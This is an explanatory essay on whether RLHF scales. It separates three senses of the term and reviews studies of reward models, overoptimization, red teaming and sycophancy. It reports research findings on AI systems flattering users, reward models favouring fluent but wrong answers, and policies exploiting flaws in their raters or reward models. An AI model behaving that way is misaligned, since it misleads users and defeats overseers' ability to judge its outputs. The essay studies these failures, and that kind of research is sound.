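# Does RLHF scale? Two claims about different quantities

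## How RLHF works and what "scales" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, above all the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of what the systems produce. People compare a model's answers. A second model learns from the comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer, and the first model is then trained to write answers that the second scores highly. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and his co-authors with popularizing the standard method. Its early uses were in simulated robotics and Atari games, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it widely known. It is now one stage of what developers call post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)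 lists it between a stage in which the model imitates good answers and a newer one that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics.

Whether RLHF "scales" is a long-running dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Sometimes both sides of the dispute appear in one paragraph. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that alignment training can yield a bonus instead of a tax, where the tax is the capability a model loses or the extra cost its developers bear. The passage on RLHF, the post's main example, begins by granting that the method "probably won't scale". It then says that RLHF made leading models less toxic and dangerous and also better at tasks and conversation, and that the major laboratories adopted it because they could not compete without it. The post also quotes Anthropic researchers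 who found a bonus in large models and a tax in small ones.

The two claims don't contradict each other. The gains are in existing models doing work that people can mostly check, while the doubt is about something later that the post never fully specifies. It comes closest in a footnote, which mentions some evidence that RLHF works better on larger models and adds that nobody knows how far to extrapolate the trend. The most natural reading of the post is that RLHF has improved with model size so far but will still fail for some future systems. One reader drew a similar distinction, replying that alignment work may on average make AI more useful, even though a safe version of a very powerful AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one.

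### The training, step by step

Pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, produces a language model that only continues text. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had RLHF and other post-training, replies in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

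*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known published recipe for getting from one to the other, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. GPT-3 then learned to imitate these answers on about 13,000 training prompts. This gives RLHF its starting point, a model that already answers questions in roughly the right form.

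Next the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a human rater, whose judgement supplies the training signal, says which is better. In Anthropic's version, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), a crowdworker sees two answers and picks the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the task. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The rankings covered 33,000 prompts.

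The comparisons train a reward model. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r. To connect such numbers to a rater's choices, researchers borrow an old statistical model of preference, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each item in a contest has some hidden strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power r, and dividing top and bottom by the strength of the chosen answer, gives

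P(rater prefers chosen to rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made come out as probable as possible. This amounts to minimizing, on average over all the comparisons, the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model gives both answers the same score, it assigns each a 50% chance of being the rater's choice, and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the rater's choice two points above the other answer, it predicts that choice with 88% confidence and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores the rater's choice two points below, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding a thousand to every score would change nothing. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning alone, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero by convention, shifting the scale so that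 the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

In the last step the language model being trained, now called the policy, practises against the reward model. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The goal is to maximize

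average of r(prompt, answer) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. Computing it involves sampling answers from the current policy, dividing the probability the policy gives each answer by the probability the starting model gave it, and averaging the natural logarithms of those ratios. An answer that has become ten times as likely has a log ratio of about 2.3, which lowers its reward by 2.3β.

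The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the exact solution to the objective, the ideal policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher. With β at 1, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, it writes it about 22,000 times as often. A small β therefore turns slight differences in score into near-certainties, whether the differences reflect better answers or the reward model's mistakes. Real training only approaches this ideal, but the penalty is there because of concern about those mistakes. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit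 overoptimization, or training against a reward model past the point where true quality stops rising with the score.

### Where human judgement enters

In InstructGPT, people wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers, and rated the finished model. Researchers chose the raters using a screening test and wrote their instructions. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model supplied every score used to train the policy.

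So the policy never trains directly on human verdicts, only on predictions of them. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6% accuracy. By that measure, the predictions are nearly as accurate as disagreement among raters allows. But the figures describe the kind of answers that raters had seen. Developers can collect new comparisons from the improved policy, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did weekly at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained models, so the reward model had to generalize to answers from a policy that its own scores were changing.

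Both formulas depend on approval, meaning how often or how strongly raters or the reward model favour an answer, and neither contains a term for whether the answer is correct. True quality, meaning how good the answer is by some more reliable standard, matters only as far as raters can detect it and care about it. Casper and colleagues write each piece of feedback as a function of the human, the example shown and random noise, so the person's actual goals are assumed and never observed.

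Even approval can mean different things. InstructGPT's raters had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted, without ever meeting them. They were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves.

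The newer stage of post-training that Lambert describes, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, bases the reward on whether the answer passes a check rather than on a model of raters' preferences. It has used a growing share of compute since late 2024, but its successes provide little evidence about RLHF in the narrow sense, where the reward comes from human preference judgements.

### What a claim of scaling has to specify

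Bai and colleagues are optimistic. They report in their abstract that RLHF "improves performance on almost all NLP evaluations" (natural language processing), and they write in the passage quoted by the LessWrong post that such training can "actually enhance the capabilities of large models". Casper and colleagues, by contrast, title one of their objections "Humans cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well". They class this problem as fundamental, meaning that a method that overcame it would no longer be a form of RLHF. They argue that because the reward model learns from approval, a policy can exploit any gap between what is good and what people judge to be good. They expect the problem to be worst with systems more capable than their judges.

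Both statements could be true of the same model. Bai and colleagues compare models of different sizes on tests with established scoring. Casper and colleagues discuss what happens when answers become harder to judge but the judges don't improve.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, conclude that RLHF "does not scale as effectively as the pretraining stage". They mean that extra computing power brings less improvement when developers use it for RLHF than when they use it for pretraining, and they suspect that inaccurate reward models or current training algorithms are the cause. This is easy to confuse with the objection of Casper and colleagues, since both can be summarised as "RLHF doesn't scale". But better algorithms might solve the problem Hou, Du and colleagues describe without overcoming the limits of human judgement.

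Hou and colleagues are at least exact about what they did, and their set-up is a good pattern for reading everyone else's. They ask how much a policy gains from larger reward models or more sampled answers when its starting point stays the same. They also ask whether a larger policy gains more when the reward model and the training strategy stay the same. In each case they name the quantity they increase, the ones they hold fixed and the test scores they measure. (Their reward model also learned from right-or-wrong labels in mathematics and programming, so their "RLHF" is somewhat wider than the narrow sense.)

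A claim that RLHF scales is testable only if it specifies all three. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but used a 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout, partly to save computing power and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Their comparison therefore covers larger policies with a reward model of fixed size, not RLHF with every component enlarged. Even within one study, results can improve as one quantity grows and worsen as another does. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a positive trend with model size for its method of selecting training prompts. But when the researchers raised the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50%, overall performance fell, which they attributed to a shortage of good prompts.

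Sorting the claims by what they increase gives three senses of the word.

| Sense | What grows | What stays fixed | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling in model size | Parameters of the policy or the reward model | The training recipe | A gain in approval or test scores that holds up or widens in larger models |
| Scaling in training effort | Preference data, sampled answers or optimization steps | Model sizes | Continued improvement as the effort rises |
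| Scaling past human evaluation | Difficulty of the outputs for the people judging them | The raters, with their time and tools | True quality of the outputs |

The entries under success matter as much as those under growth. A study of model size can reasonably use rater approval to measure success if the raters are competent at the tasks. A study of scaling past human evaluation needs a way to tell which answers are right that doesn't depend on approval, because raters who miss an error will approve the wrong answer and raise the measured result.

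The three senses of "scales" overlap in practice. A larger policy often writes answers that are harder to check, so increasing model size can also take a system beyond what its raters can judge. That may be why people switch between meanings without noticing. The threefold division is a reconstruction from how these researchers use the word, and none of them sets it out in this form. Parts of it have been published, though, the oldest about six years before InstructGPT.

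### "Scaling to handle what?"

Christiano, who later became one of the co-authors of the InstructGPT paper, took up the question in *Scalable AI control*, an essay from *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* (2016). By "AI control" he meant the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. That is what researchers now call alignment. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the field's vocabulary, records that Christiano renamed the blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment" at some point between 2016 and 2018. (Today "AI control" more often refers to safeguards meant to hold even if a model is not aligned.)

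For Christiano, a scalable technique keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable. *A possible stance for AI control research*, another of his essays, contrasts this with approaches that become unstable or unwieldy as AI improves. Christiano (2017), a set of slides also titled *Scalable AI control*, adds that the aligned system should be nearly as efficient as the unaligned one it replaces, and that both its alignment and its efficiency should survive improvements in the underlying technology. His standard therefore included a low alignment tax from early on, but it also required alignment to last as AI improved.

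Christiano acknowledges that the definition is incomplete. Under the heading "Scaling to handle what?" he argues that capability can improve in different ways, so a technique can only scale with respect to a particular kind of progress, such as faster computers or better optimization methods. For systems that learn from feedback, he proposes asking whether the technique would still work as they got better at maximizing the feedback they receive, up to a hypothetical system that always picks the highest-scoring output.

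Christiano's test explicitly assumes that reinforcement learning stays dominant and that nobody gets better at designing rewards. He thought the first assumption plausible though unlikely and the second implausible. He held reward design fixed to find out what problems it would have to solve, and said he was not offering this as a forecast. In his sense, "RLHF won't scale" means that RLHF as it now stands would break down if everything else improved. A developer who replies that the method will improve too may well be right about what will happen, but that does not refute Christiano's claim.

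He would also pass a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy or needed a constant amount of work for each new problem, but not one that depended on insights nobody had yet had. He recognized that techniques can fail in different ways. A learner whose user rewards it by pressing a button may become too capable for the user to judge. A car trained to copy a human driver also copies the few hundred milliseconds that people take to react to brake lights, so it never drives much better than the human it copies, however good the learning system becomes. In that case, the technique fails only by falling behind what other methods could do.

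A more recent distinction comes from the discussion of *The Sweet Lesson* (2025), a forum post by Jesse Hoogland, who directs the research organization Timaeus. Hoogland argues that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute, so that more computing power reliably brings more safety. One of his examples is debate, in which AI assistants argue against each other and a longer, deeper exchange is supposed to make people more confident that they are rewarding honesty. The discussion separates this property from the aim of scalable oversight, which is to extend human-level supervision to systems with superhuman abilities. Proposals such as debate often have both features, but oversight researchers tend not to state their hope that more compute will bring more safety.

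RLHF also comes up in that discussion, as a method that improves with more compute until the reward model's score and the true reward diverge. In the table's terms, this claim is about training effort, and partly about size, since a larger reward model is said to delay the divergence. It does not cover cases where the people who supplied the comparisons could not tell the better answer from the worse one. A larger reward model trained on those comparisons would predict these people's choices more accurately, including their mistakes.

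## What improves when larger models are trained with RLHF

Most of the evidence that RLHF scales with model size dates from 2020 to 2022, when researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic trained models of several sizes in the same way and compared the results. Those models are now several generations old, though the LessWrong post on negative alignment taxes still quoted one of the papers in 2024. The researchers measured improvement with an answer key, paid raters, or a reward model trained on raters' judgments, and how well a result reflects true quality depends on which they used.

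Bai and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training reward models and policies at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion (52B) parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. Some crowdworkers asked an assistant for help with any text task they liked and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. Others tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful answer, which the reward model then learned to score lower. Most of the results come from a fixed set of about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons. But nearly all the answers the crowdworkers compared came from 52B models, so the smaller policies learned from judgements of writing unlike their own.

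### Tests with an answer key

The best-known result comes from tests that crowdworkers didn't mark. Bai and colleagues compared each RLHF model with the plain language model of the same size on question answering, common sense, trivia and story completion. They ran the tests zero-shot, where the model sees only the question, and few-shot, where it first sees several solved examples. RLHF made the small models worse on a wide range of tests. It improved the 13B and 52B models on every zero-shot test except TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, and left their few-shot results about the same. Bai and colleagues place the change from alignment tax to alignment bonus at around 10 billion parameters.

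The gain from RLHF appears in zero-shot tests, where the model has to infer from the question alone what sort of answer is wanted. It mostly disappears in few-shot tests, where examples make this clear. This suggests that RLHF made existing knowledge easier to access and added little new knowledge, although the tests don't prove it.

Programming showed the same pattern. The researchers gave ordinary conversational RLHF to models with extra training on Python code, then tested them on HumanEval, where a model writes the body of a function from its description and a computer runs the result. RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones. The feedback contained very little code, and the researchers doubted that their crowdworkers knew much programming. But the researchers call the gains modest, here and on their other tests. They got slightly better results with a simpler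 method, which was to skip RLHF and put a few sample conversations with a helpful assistant, some of them about code, before the code model's question.

Anthropic had already found that a prompt could improve large models without any reinforcement learning. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote 14 conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, and placed all 4,600 words of them before each test question. On two Python tests, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the 13B and 52B models better. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, it made every model slightly worse, with no clear dependence on size. Large models can therefore gain from alignment methods much simpler than RLHF, though these methods can also slightly lower their scores on some tests. The later RLHF study started from models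 that Anthropic had trained to behave as if the prompt were always there, so some of the difference between its RLHF models and plain models may be due to the prompt.

Bai and colleagues raise two more complications. Their multiple-choice format lists the answer options, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Scores can therefore jump with size in a way they call arguably misleading. The feedback also came from 52B models, so it may have suited large models better. The training recipe matters too. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint that collects findings of this kind, Canale (2026) notes that RLHF made InstructGPT worse on some public language tests and that OpenAI greatly reduced the loss by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues did not do this.

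This doesn't change the main finding that a tax seen in small models need not appear in large ones. Bai and colleagues warn in a footnote that alignment research on small models alone could mislead "if naively extrapolated to larger models". They were thinking of people who might conclude from small models that alignment reduces capability, but the warning applies equally to extending their own trend beyond 52B, since a trend that has changed sign once could do so again. They do offer a reason to expect the bonus to last. Other research had found that larger models learn more efficiently from fine-tuning and forget less of what they already know, and that explanation gives no reason for the bonus to end at 52B.

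The result for honesty is in some ways more surprising, because the crowdworkers training the models did little fact-checking. RLHF raised the scores of large models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions its designers chose so that larger models would do worse, and the effect grew with size. The crowdworkers were told to reward honest answers and reminded that "lying isn't helpful". But the researchers didn't expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work.

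Bai and colleagues argue that a truly helpful model should need no examples, so its zero-shot score should match the few-shot score of a model not trained with RLHF. On TruthfulQA, RLHF closed slightly less than half of the gap to that score, and they say results on the other tests also fell well short. They did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest.

### What raters preferred

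OpenAI had compared sizes two years earlier on a much narrower task. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. A 1.3B model trained with RLHF won 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries won 43%. A 6.7B model with RLHF did better than the 1.3B one, and the researchers concluded that training with human feedback "also benefits from scale". Each policy had a reward model of the same size, so the larger policy also had a larger reward model.

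The models had learned to write longer summaries, which people tended to like. Adjusting for length took about five percentage points off the RLHF models' scores, but people still preferred the 6.7B model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

The labellers in this experiment were fairly reliable. Anyone can check a short summary by reading the post, and Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring how often they agreed with the researchers. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). In an earlier project, labellers had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought rather poor, so good judgements took some effort to get even on a task this easy to check.

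Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the 1.3B version of InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. The 175B InstructGPT beat the 175B GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. RLHF, together with the imitation stage before it, can therefore increase raters' preference for a model more than a hundredfold increase in size does. These results don't show whether the benefit grows with model size. Testing that would require comparing the gain at 1.3B with the gain at 175B, each measured against a model of the same size without either stage of training.

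Bai and colleagues report something close to that comparison. They turned the crowdworkers' choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Raters preferred larger models and preferred RLHF models, but RLHF added about the same number of points at each size. On a graph of score against model size, the line for the RLHF models runs roughly parallel to the line for the models they started from. This counts as scaling in the weaker sense that the gain doesn't fade as models get larger. In the test results, by contrast, the effect of RLHF went from negative to positive.

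These crowdworkers were less dependable than OpenAI's labellers. Anthropic chose them mainly for the quality of their writing, on the theory that people who held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. In a later check, they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They also preferred the best RLHF model to professional writers in about 57% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues advise caution about that figure, because many of the comparisons used "softball questions" that a model could easily answer well.

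Raters may have reached their limit in an earlier experiment by Askell and colleagues. Crowdworkers made about 6,000 comparisons between assistants of different sizes. Most of the assistants used the long prompt, and none had RLHF. The Elo score rose steadily with each multiplication of size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the raters, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly.

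The researchers didn't repeat the comparison with better-trained raters, so it's also possible that the crowdworkers mostly asked for things a 13B model could already do as well as a 52B one. But if the researchers were right, these raters could no longer tell which answers were better by 2021, and a graph of their approval would have missed a real improvement. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they preferred worse answers.

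### Larger reward models

Reward models also improve with size. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven of them, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the model's size raised its accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.8%, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1%. Trained on all the data, the 6.7B reward model predicted the labellers' choices almost as well as a single human could.

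Larger reward models were also more sensitive to details of meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, a 1.3B reward model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time and a 6.7B one 97.2%. The larger model was still biased toward longer summaries. When an edit made a summary both shorter and better, the model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy trained against this reward model would have some incentive to be wordy.

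Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their own results on helpfulness:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. This is what they mean by a roughly log-linear trend, in which each doubling adds about the same amount. With natural logarithms, doubling the model adds about half a percentage point and doubling the data adds about one. Going all the way from 13 million parameters to 52 billion adds just under six points. In OpenAI's experiment a doubling of size had been worth more than a doubling of data, so the exchange rate between the two depends on the task. When Bai and colleagues trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons they found no simple trend at all, because accuracy changed rather abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

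Askell and colleagues examined whether larger models benefit more from learning from comparisons than from imitating good examples. On tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarization, learning from comparisons worked much better and often improved faster with model size. On pass-or-fail tasks, such as writing a program that works, the two methods performed about the same. They considered this encouraging for RLHF, whose reward models learn from judgements about degrees of quality.

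Larger models also handled conflicting goals better. A model can avoid all harm by refusing every request, so training for harmlessness tends to make it less helpful. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight, a 13-million-parameter reward model lost 7.4% in accuracy on helpfulness, but a 52-billion-parameter one lost only 1.5%.

Bai and colleagues then tested how well reward models hold up when a policy is trained to score highly on them. They split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against the first reward model and also scored its answers with the second, which had no influence on the training. The two scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples, then separated, with the first reward model giving higher scores than the second. In a variant where each policy trained against a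 reward model of its own size, policies with small reward models scored poorly when a 52B model evaluated them. Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust.

The accuracy figures measure how well a reward model predicts raters' judgments, including their mistakes. Those mistakes also limit the robustness test. It can detect a policy that exploits quirks in one half of the data, but Bai and colleagues point out that it isn't conclusive, because both reward models may fail in the same way. If crowdworkers tended to trust a confident tone, for instance, both halves of the data would contain that preference. Both reward models would then score a confident wrong answer highly, and the test would miss a policy that exploited the raters' mistake.

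The reward model's accuracy also fell as the answers improved. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted 74% of raters' choices between answers from their early assistant, 70% when an earlier reward model had picked the best of several attempts, and 67% when the answers came from RLHF policies. They expected good answers to be harder to rank because telling them apart may take more skill, the data contain fewer of them, and two good answers are often close in quality. We can't tell from the drop alone which reason matters most, or how much the raters themselves struggled.

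### Attacks on models of three sizes

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports that RLHF models become harder to attack as they grow. In red teaming, people deliberately try to get harmful answers out of a model. Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts on assistants with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The study compared RLHF models with plain language models, models given a helpful-assistant prompt, and models that generated 16 answers and kept those a reward model rated least harmful. The software assigned attackers to models at random, and they didn't know which kind they were facing.

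After each conversation, the attacker rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. A reward model trained to recognize harmful answers also scored the conversation, and the researchers used the score of the assistant's worst reply. By the reward model's scores, RLHF models became steadily safer as they grew larger, while the other three kinds stayed about the same. But the attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model.

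So the headline finding depends on the reward model, and the RLHF assistants had trained to maximize that kind of reward model's scores. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that they expected RLHF models to do well on the measure by design. Larger policies may have become less harmful, or they may have become better at earning high scores, and the trend is consistent with either. It is also less impressive next to the models that chose among 16 answers. Those had about the same harmlessness scores at every size, and the RLHF models only drew level with them at 52B. (They were often safe because they were evasive.)

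The attackers weren't ideal judges either. When three other people reviewed a sample of 1,000 conversations, agreement about which attacks had succeeded was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It reached 0.55 at best, after the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure and left out the attacker's own. Some attacks asked how to make a bomb or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that the crowdworkers had the expertise to tell whether the answers would work. They could mistake useless instructions for dangerous ones, or think an accurate answer was safe because its language was vague.

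Later studies of attacks don't settle whether larger models are easier or harder to break. In one study listed in Canale's survey, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) had no relation to size within model families from 7B to 70B. In another study it lists, larger models were easier to break with prompts containing a long series of examples, because it took fewer examples.

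### Sycophancy

Some behaviour gets worse as models get larger, and the best-known example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe. Ethan Perez and colleagues tested for it in 2022 by having users state their views before asking a question, and Canale cites their work as showing that larger language models are more sycophantic. According to *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Perez's team also found that RLHF increased sycophancy in Anthropic's models, which had up to 52 billion parameters.

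The 2023 paper repeated the tests on PaLM, a family of Google models, using 1,000 examples for each of three tasks. The researchers measured sycophancy without a rater, by counting how often the model's answer matched the user's stated opinion on questions where that opinion wasn't objectively correct. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8B model to the 62B model and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. It also rose after instruction tuning.

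The increase appeared in PaLM models both with and without instruction tuning, so RLHF can't be the whole cause. Larger models may simply be better at working out what kind of person is asking and what that person would say. If RLHF adds to the tendency, as Perez and colleagues reportedly found, it is probably because raters like answers that agree with them. Either way, larger models aren't always better aligned, since they were worse on this measure.

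Results from 2026 are mixed. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small open-weight models that score pictures of fantasy characters, and found that sycophancy fell sharply as size increased (a correlation of −0.96). The reported significance levels imply that it tested only about six models. The paper hypothesizes that small models may give generous scores because those are safe under RLHF, and that larger models may have seen more examples of honest criticism. If the second hypothesis is right, differences in training data explain part of the apparent effect of size.

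Canale also describes a preprint on Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that handle both images and text, in which visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% at 7B to 95.3% at 72B. Over the same range, the models improved on another measure, as their use of shortcuts based on language alone fell from 27.5% to 4.7%. Canale's own pilot study, on text models from 0.5B to 72B, could not determine whether sycophancy becomes easier or harder to correct relative to size. It used a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. These newer studies give useful evidence about size, but they don't isolate RLHF as the 2022 experiments did by training a whole series of models with one recipe.

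### Why checkable tasks leave the other claim open

The strongest evidence here that RLHF scales with model size comes from tests with answer keys. RLHF improved Anthropic's 13B and 52B models on most of these tests, but not its smaller models. Because the tests don't depend on raters, the gains can't be dismissed as models learning to impress people.

The size comparisons barely tested whether RLHF scales past what humans can evaluate. Nearly all the feedback in Bai and colleagues' study was about answers from 52B models, so the crowdworkers' task was equally hard whether their feedback trained a policy with 13 million parameters or one with 52 billion.

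As an optimist could point out, the gains in programming and truthfulness show that the benefits of RLHF can reach beyond what raters can check. Feedback from crowdworkers who probably couldn't program improved a model's programming, and feedback from crowdworkers who rarely checked facts made models more truthful. But the crowdworkers gave almost no feedback about code, so the reward model had little chance to learn any mistaken ideas they had about it. To test the pessimists' claim, one would ask people who can't program to choose between programs, train a model on their choices, and then run the code it writes. If the raters favoured neat comments and confident explanations over working code, the training would reward those instead. A rise in HumanEval scores after training on ordinary conversation can't rule this out.

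Bai and colleagues' reward models did fail in this way on a few examples. In the worst case, someone asks how American presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests Google. The other is long and fluent, but states that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them (the correct numbers are 538 and 270). The reward models strongly preferred the second answer. Anthropic's researchers had written it, so it differed from the model-written answers in the training data, which may be why it was so effective. But in all three of the largest reward model's confident errors on this set of examples, a polished and misleading answer beat an honest admission of ignorance.

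In a second example, the trained assistant was asked for the origin of the word "gaol" and gave a plausible history with subtle mistakes, which Bai and colleagues thought most readers would miss without a reference book. They concluded that "once model errors become sufficiently subtle, they will no longer be penalized appropriately". They therefore doubted that human feedback was the right way to train honesty, or anything else for which people aren't the best source of information.

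Bai and colleagues claimed that RLHF was a reasonable way to make models helpful and harmless "at present capability levels", meaning those of 2022. They had studied average behaviour, not the worst cases. They worried that the training might align models only "on the surface", and found that the gender biases of RLHF models closely followed those of the underlying models. They wrote that they took seriously the concern that such techniques might stop working as AI becomes more capable, and that researchers needed to begin developing other methods. Stiennon and colleagues had already left the problem of tasks that people can't easily evaluate to future work, and suggested training AI systems to help people judge them.

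## What more RLHF training buys

Engineers who say that RLHF doesn't scale often mean that adding comparisons, sampled answers or training steps soon brings very little improvement. This could happen even if every rater were right every time, because the policy trains against a reward model that only approximates the raters' judgments.

### Where the curve turns down

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far one can optimize a policy against a reward model before its answers get worse. Paying people to judge answers throughout would have cost too much, so the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called the "gold" model, stood in for them. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with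 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers, the reward model picks its favourite, and no further training takes place. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the best-of-n curve is

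gold score = d(α − βd).

α sets how steeply the score rises at first, and β sets how soon the small model's errors make it fall. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets, so the curve bends more gently. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could train against them for longer before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

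Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose its score is true quality plus random noise, and both vary by the same amount. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects for noise as much as for quality, so each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, and quality still rises. For quality to fall, the reward model must make consistent errors on answers unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep favouring longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

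Collecting fresh comparisons from the improved policy should delay the fall. Gao and colleagues estimate that covering the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add β · d · log k to the final gold score. They derived this from their formula for reinforcement learning and some simplifying assumptions, but did not test it.

### Returns on extra effort

Hou and colleagues tested how much additional RLHF training helps, using larger models and mostly problems with known answers. They trained more than 20 models with about 9, 32 or 200 billion parameters on a mixture of conversation, mathematics and programming.

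Hou and colleagues first varied how many answers the policy generates for each prompt during training, from 1 to 16. Most of the benefit came between 1 and 4. Before RLHF, their 9B policy averaged 50.7 on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Training with a 32B reward model raised the average to 53.5 with 4 answers per prompt and 53.6 with 16. With a 9B reward model, the averages were 52.3 with 4 answers and 53.0 with 16. They recommend sampling about 4 or 8 answers.

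They also trained on more than 200,000 prompts and tested the policy along the way. The reward rose steadily throughout, but scores in mathematics and programming improved quickly at the start and then hardly moved, so the reward alone would have been a misleading measure of progress.

Scaling looked more promising for the reward models themselves. Training them on more mathematics questions made them better at picking correct solutions, and the improvement was almost linear in the number of questions. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports similarly smooth progress for its POLAR reward models. Their error on held-out data fell along a power law as model size or computing power grew, which is the same kind of curve that pretraining follows.

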